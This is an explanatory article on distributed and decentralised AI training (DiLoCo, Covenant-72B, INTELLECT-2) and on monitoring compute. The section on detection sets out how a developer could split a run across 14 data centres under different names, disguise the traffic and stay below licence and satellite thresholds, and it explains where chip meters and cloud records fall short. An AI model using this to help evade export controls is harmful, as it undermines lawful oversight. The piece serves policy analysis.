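Large companies turn to distributed training mainly to get enough electricity. Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet* points out that five gigawatts are easier to find across several counties or states than in one place. OpenAI trained GPT-4.5 in more than one data centre, as Google did Gemini 1.5, but neither company has said how far apart the sites were. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?* sketches a 10-gigawatt run across a dozen sites thousands of kilometres apart, though Epoch expects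 developers to build multi-gigawatt sites first. Each site would need about 830 megawatts, as much as the Stargate site in Abilene has now, so none would go unnoticed.

Decentralised training could be much harder to detect. Start-ups such as Prime Intellect and Nous Research want to pool chips over the internet and build models that belong to their contributors. Standard training methods cannot do this because they exchange gradients at every step. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) calculates that training a model like DeepSeek-V3 with standard methods over typical home connections would take 5,000 years.

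### How DiLoCo works

Most of these projects use some form of DiLoCo, short for "distributed low-communication", which researchers at Google DeepMind introduced in 2023. Douillard, Rush and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training*, describe the original method and a newer version. The original goes like this:

1. Every site starts with the same copy of the model.
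2. Each site trains its copy alone for many steps, often between 30 and 500, on its own share of the data.
3. Each site subtracts its new parameters from the ones it started with. The difference records everything it has learned since the last exchange.
4. The sites share these differences and average them.
5. An outer update applies the average to the old shared parameters. It has momentum, which means that it also carries on some way in the direction of earlier updates.
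6. Every site replaces its copy with the result and returns to step 2.

Step 5 could average the sites' models without momentum, but the resulting models are noticeably worse. The sites also can't train alone for too long, because their copies drift apart and the average stops being a good model.

The saving is easy to work out. Take a model with 100 billion parameters. At two bytes each, a full set of changes comes to 200 gigabytes, or 1,600 gigabits. Over a link that carries 10 gigabits per second:

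1,600 ÷ 10 = 160 seconds

If a training step takes 20 seconds, as in Meta's test on 98,000 chips, and each exchange of changes between sites takes 160 seconds, then exchanging after every step keeps the chips busy only 11% of the time. Exchanging once every 500 steps keeps them busy 98% of the time, because they work for 10,000 seconds between exchanges.

A larger model, such as LongCat-2.0 with 1.6 trillion parameters, would take 43 minutes per exchange on the same link, and the chips would be busy 80% of the time. Developers can shrink the changes before sending them. Using four bits per parameter instead of sixteen would cut the exchange to 11 minutes and keep the chips busy 94% of the time.

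Some methods send only the biggest changes. Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026), in *Covenant-72B*, divide the parameters into blocks of 4,096 and send the 64 largest changes in each. Every change takes 2 bits for its value and 12 for its position:

64 × (2 + 12) ÷ 4,096 ≈ 0.22 bits per parameter

That is 146 times less than the usual 32 bits. Each site keeps a running record of what it left out and adds it to later messages, so small changes eventually get through.

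Google's newer version also removes most of the waiting. It cuts the model into 24 pieces and sends one piece per step while the chips carry on training. A central program combines the changes from whichever sites have sent them, without waiting for the rest, so one broken site no longer stops the others. In a simulation with eight data centres, this needed 0.84 gigabits per second of bandwidth, compared with 198 for standard training.

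### What developers have trained this way

The table shows the largest internet-based runs with published figures, and a test Google ran between its own data centres. The compute figures follow from the usual rule.

| Run | Parameters | Sites and hardware | Training compute (FLOP) | Time spent computing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 (2024) | 10 billion | Up to 14 servers, 112 H100s | 6 × 10²² | 82% |
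| Consilience (2025) | 40 billion | Not stated | 2.9 × 10²³ | Not stated |
| Covenant-72B (2026) | 72 billion | Up to 20 groups of at least eight B200s | 4.8 × 10²³ | 94.5% |
| Google test (2026) | 12 billion | Data centres in four US regions | Not stated | Not stated |

The Covenant run is the largest of these, but it used only about a thousandth of the compute Epoch AI estimates for Grok 4, and a twentieth of the estimate for LongCat-2.0. A single building with 10,000 H100s could finish the same run in less than two days.

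It was also open to anyone with the hardware, and at least 70 participants joined at some point. A participant could cheat by sending useless or copied changes, so a validator program tested whether each contribution improved the model on the data assigned to that participant. Those who did useful work earned rewards through a blockchain.

Lidin and colleagues compared Covenant-72B with two conventionally trained models of similar size, Llama 2 and LLM360's K2. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, Covenant-72B scored 67.1%, Llama 2 65.6% and K2 65.5%. On HellaSwag, a test of everyday reasoning, Covenant-72B scored 80.6%, below both. The three models learned from different data, and Llama 2 dates from 2023, so these scores do not isolate the effect of spreading out the training. Consilience scored only 24.2% on MMLU, where guessing gives 25%.

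The 94.5% comes from 20 minutes of training followed by 70 seconds of communication. Lidin and colleagues say they limited each participant's download speed to 500 megabits per second, but this is hard to reconcile with their compression figures. At 0.22 bits per parameter, each set of changes takes about 2 gigabytes, and a participant has to download 19 of them. That would take ten minutes at the stated speed, lowering the share of time spent computing below 70%. The links were probably faster than stated, or the participants downloaded less than described.

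Google's test is better evidence for what a large company can do. *Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026) reports that links of 2 to 5 gigabits per second were enough to train the 12-billion-parameter model, more than 20 times faster than with conventional synchronisation. Many data centres already have such links.

Time spent computing also leaves out a second cost, which is that the model may learn less from each operation. Epoch AI infers from earlier DiLoCo experiments that going from one site to eight is like losing a third of the training compute, so a developer needs 1.5 times as much to get the same model. If every further eightfold increase costs the same again:

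Extra compute factor ≈ 1.5^(log₈ of the number of sites)

That gives 1.7 for 14 sites, 2.5 for 100 and 6 for 10,000. The formula may be too pessimistic for large models. Douillard and colleagues trained models of up to 9 billion parameters in eight separate groups and found almost no loss on benchmarks. Kryś and colleagues cite evidence that DiLoCo compares better with standard training as models grow. But nothing in the table comes near 100 sites.

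### How far the approach could grow

Bandwidth probably won't be the first limit. INTELLECT-1 used only two of the available ways to reduce the bandwidth needed, exchanging updates infrequently and sending them as 8-bit numbers. Epoch AI estimates that stronger compression would allow a model eight times as large, which a developer would normally train with 64 times the compute. Sending updates while training continues could allow another fourfold increase in compute. Together, these methods would let INTELLECT-1's set-up support a training run of about 1.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, more than was used for LongCat-2.0, though nobody has tested all of them together at that size.

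Memory is a harder problem for small contributors. In DiLoCo, every site holds a complete copy of the model. Training LongCat-2.0 takes about 29 terabytes of memory, the capacity of 360 H100s, so a person with one server could not take part.

Other methods divide the model between participants. Pluralis Research gives each participant a few layers and compresses the data that passes between them up to 100-fold, and it has trained an 8-billion-parameter model this way. Toth and Oprisa (2026), in *Decentralised AI Training and Inference with BlockTrain*, give each part of the model its own training goal, so a participant can work on one part without waiting for the others. Their small test model performed almost as well as a conventionally trained one on Wikipedia text. In their simulations, quality fell sharply when fewer than about 60% of the updates arrived on time. The models trained with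 these methods are far smaller than frontier models.

The hardest thing to find is enough chips. Covenant's network, the largest active one Epoch AI found in late 2025, completed about 9 × 10¹⁷ operations per second, roughly a three-hundredth of what a frontier data centre could do. Epoch AI used two precedents to guess how far such networks might expand:

- At its peak, Folding@home, a volunteer project that simulates proteins, reached 2.4 × 10¹⁸ operations per second. In 100 days that would be 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, about as much as GPT-4.
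- Bitcoin's network contains about $30 billion worth of equipment. The same money would buy a gigawatt AI site, enough for a run of about 3 × 10²⁷ FLOP.

Bitcoin is the comparison more favorable to distributed AI training, because its miners earn money directly from their machines. But AI networks would have to pay chip owners as much as the owners could get by renting out their chips.

Compute for decentralised runs grew about 20-fold a year from 2020 to 2025, compared with fivefold for frontier runs. If both trends continued, decentralised runs would catch up around mid-2031. Epoch AI doubts that they will reach the frontier this decade, and the newest run supports that view. Covenant-72B used eight times as much compute as INTELLECT-1 did about 15 months earlier, a growth rate of only about fivefold a year. Two runs are too few to establish a trend, but that rate would only match the growth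 of frontier runs, so the gap would not close.

### Why reinforcement learning is easier to spread out

In reinforcement learning, copies of the model attempt tasks independently, so a contributor's computer can work alone:

1. It downloads a recent version of the model.
2. It generates attempts at the tasks it receives.
3. It sends back the text and the scores.
4. A central cluster uses them to update the model, then publishes a new version.

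An attempt of 10,000 tokens takes only about 40 kilobytes to send, but a 32-billion-parameter model is 64 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter and takes 17 minutes to download at 500 megabits per second. Contributors therefore keep generating attempts with a version that is a few updates old while the new one downloads. This does little harm if the delay is short.

Prime Intellect used this method in 2025 to train INTELLECT-2, a 32-billion-parameter model. More than 800 computers generated attempts, and together they did four times as much computing as the machines that updated the model. The ratio was this high partly because the software discarded groups of attempts that had all scored the same, which the model can't learn from.

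Kryś and colleagues say that a model can easily run forwards 1,000 times for every update. This makes an update seem to need less computation than it does, because each forward run produces one token, while the update covers the whole text at once. Updating on an attempt takes more arithmetic than generating it, but generation still takes most of the chip time because memory speed limits it.

Step 4 still needs a proper cluster, because updating a model takes around 18 bytes of memory per parameter, while running it takes two or fewer. Kryś and colleagues note that one Apple desktop computer with 512 gigabytes of memory can run DeepSeek-R1, which has 671 billion parameters. To fit, each parameter must take up no more than six bits. Training the same model would need about 12 terabytes of memory.

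The results so far are modest. A later evaluation found that INTELLECT-2 did slightly worse than the model it started from, although the training recipe may have been the cause. Prime Intellect went back to a single cluster for INTELLECT-3. The method could still help a country short of good chips, because its developers could reserve their best cluster for updating the model.

### What becomes harder to detect or stop

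Suppose a Chinese developer wants to rent 10,000 H100s abroad for a 10²⁵-FLOP run. The American rule of November 2026 requires a licence once a data centre provides Chinese customers with the equivalent of about 760 H100s. The developer could instead rent about 714 chips in each of 14 data centres under different names and train across the sites with DiLoCo. Each site would have enough memory for a model the size of LongCat-2.0. The 1.7-fold penalty for using 14 sites would lengthen the run from 39 days to about 65.

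The rule counts data centres that share work over a network as one, so a training run split among them would still need a licence. But each operator sees only its own customer. Kryś and colleagues call such splitting "compute structuring", after splitting a bank deposit to avoid a reporting limit. An operator could look for regular exchanges with the same outside addresses. With DiLoCo, however, the sites might exchange 200 gigabytes every three hours, which could look like a backup, and the developer could vary the timing. Cloud companies would have to compare records to recognise the pattern.

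The sites would also attract less attention. At the estimated 25 megawatts per 20,000 H100s, each of the 14 sites would draw about 0.9 megawatts before cooling, so a satellite search for unusually large data centres would miss them.

A run is also harder to stop when participants coordinate directly instead of through one company that the authorities can go to. The network can lose some participants and carry on, and anyone who has saved the latest version of the model can restart training elsewhere. Kryś and colleagues found no project in 2025 that had fully removed central control. The Covenant run still depended on a validator, on storage from the American company Cloudflare and on one blockchain, so there were several places to interrupt it.

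Low-communication training does not reduce the number of chips a developer needs, and spreading it over many sites increases that number. Kryś and colleagues therefore expect export controls to stay relevant. They also expect the largest companies to stay ahead, since these companies can use the same methods on far more chips. Limiting the supply of chips works wherever the chips end up, while monitoring large sites fails if the developer avoids them.

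Spreading out a run does, however, make small-scale chip smuggling more serious, because a developer using DiLoCo could pre-train a model on several small batches of smuggled chips without gathering them in one place. Douillard and colleagues mixed two generations of Google's TPUs, whose speeds differed by 18% or more, in one run without losing quality. Those chips share software, so the result does not show that a developer could easily combine Nvidia and Huawei chips.

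### Ways to keep track of chips and training

Researchers have proposed many ways to track computing power after its sale. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* rates them by how close they are to use, and the UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* discusses which could support an international agreement. The table draws on both.

| Method | Status | What it could show | What it would miss |
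|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud companies' records | Exist for billing | Who rented how many chips, and for how long | Privately owned chips, runs split between companies |
| Power meters and heat images | Usable for rough detection | That a site runs a lot of hardware | What the hardware is doing |
| Chip registry | Proposed | Who should have each chip | Chips that change hands secretly |
| Location checks | Possible now or soon | Roughly where a chip is | Who is using it remotely |
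| Tamper-detecting meters added to servers | Proposed | Energy use and traffic between chips | The content of the calculation |
| Meters built into chips | No working prototypes | How many operations a chip has done | Chips without the meter |
| Treaty inspections and jointly run data centres | Proposed | Whether declared sites follow the rules | Undeclared sites |

Cloud records are the easiest place to start. A cloud provider can count a customer's chip-hours and raise a warning at some fraction of a legal threshold without looking at the customer's code. The 10²⁵-FLOP run takes about 9.4 million H100-hours at a single site. A warning at a tenth of that would catch each of the 14 shares in the example, which take about 1.1 million hours each. It would miss them if the developer split the run across 27 sites, which is about the most it could use with each site still able to hold the model.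 A lower limit would catch those shares too, but also many ordinary customers. Even the one-tenth limit is equivalent to only 1,300 chips running for a month.

Cloud companies can also try to recognise training from its use of power, memory and networks. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites software that identified AI training with 95% accuracy, but if training is rare, most of the software's alarms could be false. Suppose 10 of every 1,000 jobs are AI training and the software misclassifies 5% of each kind. It will flag 9 or 10 of the training jobs and about 50 others, so only about one alarm in six will be correct. Nobody has systematically tested how well such software works when customers disguise their jobs, and its accuracy falls when they split a run between providers.

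A location check can measure how long a chip takes to answer a message. A server in a known place sends the message, and the chip replies using a secret key that only it holds. Signals in optical fibre cover about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a round trip of 10 milliseconds or less puts the chip at most 1,000 kilometres away. This could reveal that a chip sold to Malaysia is now in northern China, but not that a Chinese developer is using a chip that never left Malaysia.

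Meters inside chips could in principle add up the operations in a run, wherever the chips are. Researchers have proposed three designs:

- Nvidia's H100 already has counters for operations and data traffic. Adapting them would be the cheapest option, but Nvidia made them for finding faults and software can get at them, so a determined owner could probably falsify the count.
- A separate guard processor in a sealed case could check everything that enters or leaves the AI chip. It is easier to protect, but might slow the chip down.
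- Thousands of small security blocks across the chip could each demand a valid licence before letting it work. With 10,000 blocks of 40,000 transistors each, they would take up about 0.5% of an H100's transistors. An attacker would have to defeat many of them, but none has a case to protect it.

Chip companies would need an estimated 18 months to 4 years to develop such a system, and enough of the new chips would take another 4 years to spread. If they had started in the spring of 2026, the system would be ready between late 2031 and 2034. By then China may be making many more chips of its own, and no foreign designer could put a meter in those. The UN Scientific Advisory Board reports that experts disagree widely, with the most optimistic thinking that rival states could have hardware they both trust in production within two years, for tens of millions of dollars, and the most pessimistic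 thinking it is impossible.

Under a treaty, developers could announce large runs in advance, and cloud companies would check for an announcement before providing the chips. Inspectors could then compare the declared work with readings from power and network meters. This comparison would also help detect distributed training, because the chips within each site exchange a lot of data even when the sites rarely communicate. States could also jointly build and guard data centres, so that none had to let another into its own. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* argues that the aim should be to make tampering evident, as in nuclear inspections, since no chip can withstand every attack by a state that owns it.

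### Whether compute is too general to govern

Sceptics can draw on much of this evidence. The same chips forecast the weather, recommend videos, answer customers' questions and train models, and measuring their power use does not show which task they are doing. A monitoring system detailed enough to find the few dangerous training runs would have to cover many harmless ones, and companies and armed forces would resist because the readings could expose their secrets. As training became more efficient, the system would also have to extend to ever smaller users.

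Defenders reply that governments already oversee other general-purpose things through the companies that handle them. Banks check customers' identities to prevent money laundering, even though most payments are innocent. The UN Scientific Advisory Board suggests that cloud companies could do something similar for the largest training runs. Such rules can be useful without catching every offender, because hiding a run takes extra chips and time.

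The reply works well for limits on supply, since a government can restrict how many chips a rival buys without knowing how they will be used. It works less well for finding one forbidden run, because a cloud company may see only that a customer is using 700 chips, whereas a bank can see where a payment goes. The bank comparison holds best for frontier runs that need tens of thousands of chips, because splitting those into inconspicuous pieces would take dozens of sites, each with an unsuspecting operator.

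The sceptics have the better case on smaller runs. A group that needs only 160 chips, as the Covenant participants did, can find them in many countries. Kryś and colleagues suggest judging such projects by how much risk they add to what open-weight models already make possible. Governments may not need to stop projects that stay far behind the frontier. The methods could also have benefits, such as letting hospitals or companies train a shared model without handing over their data.
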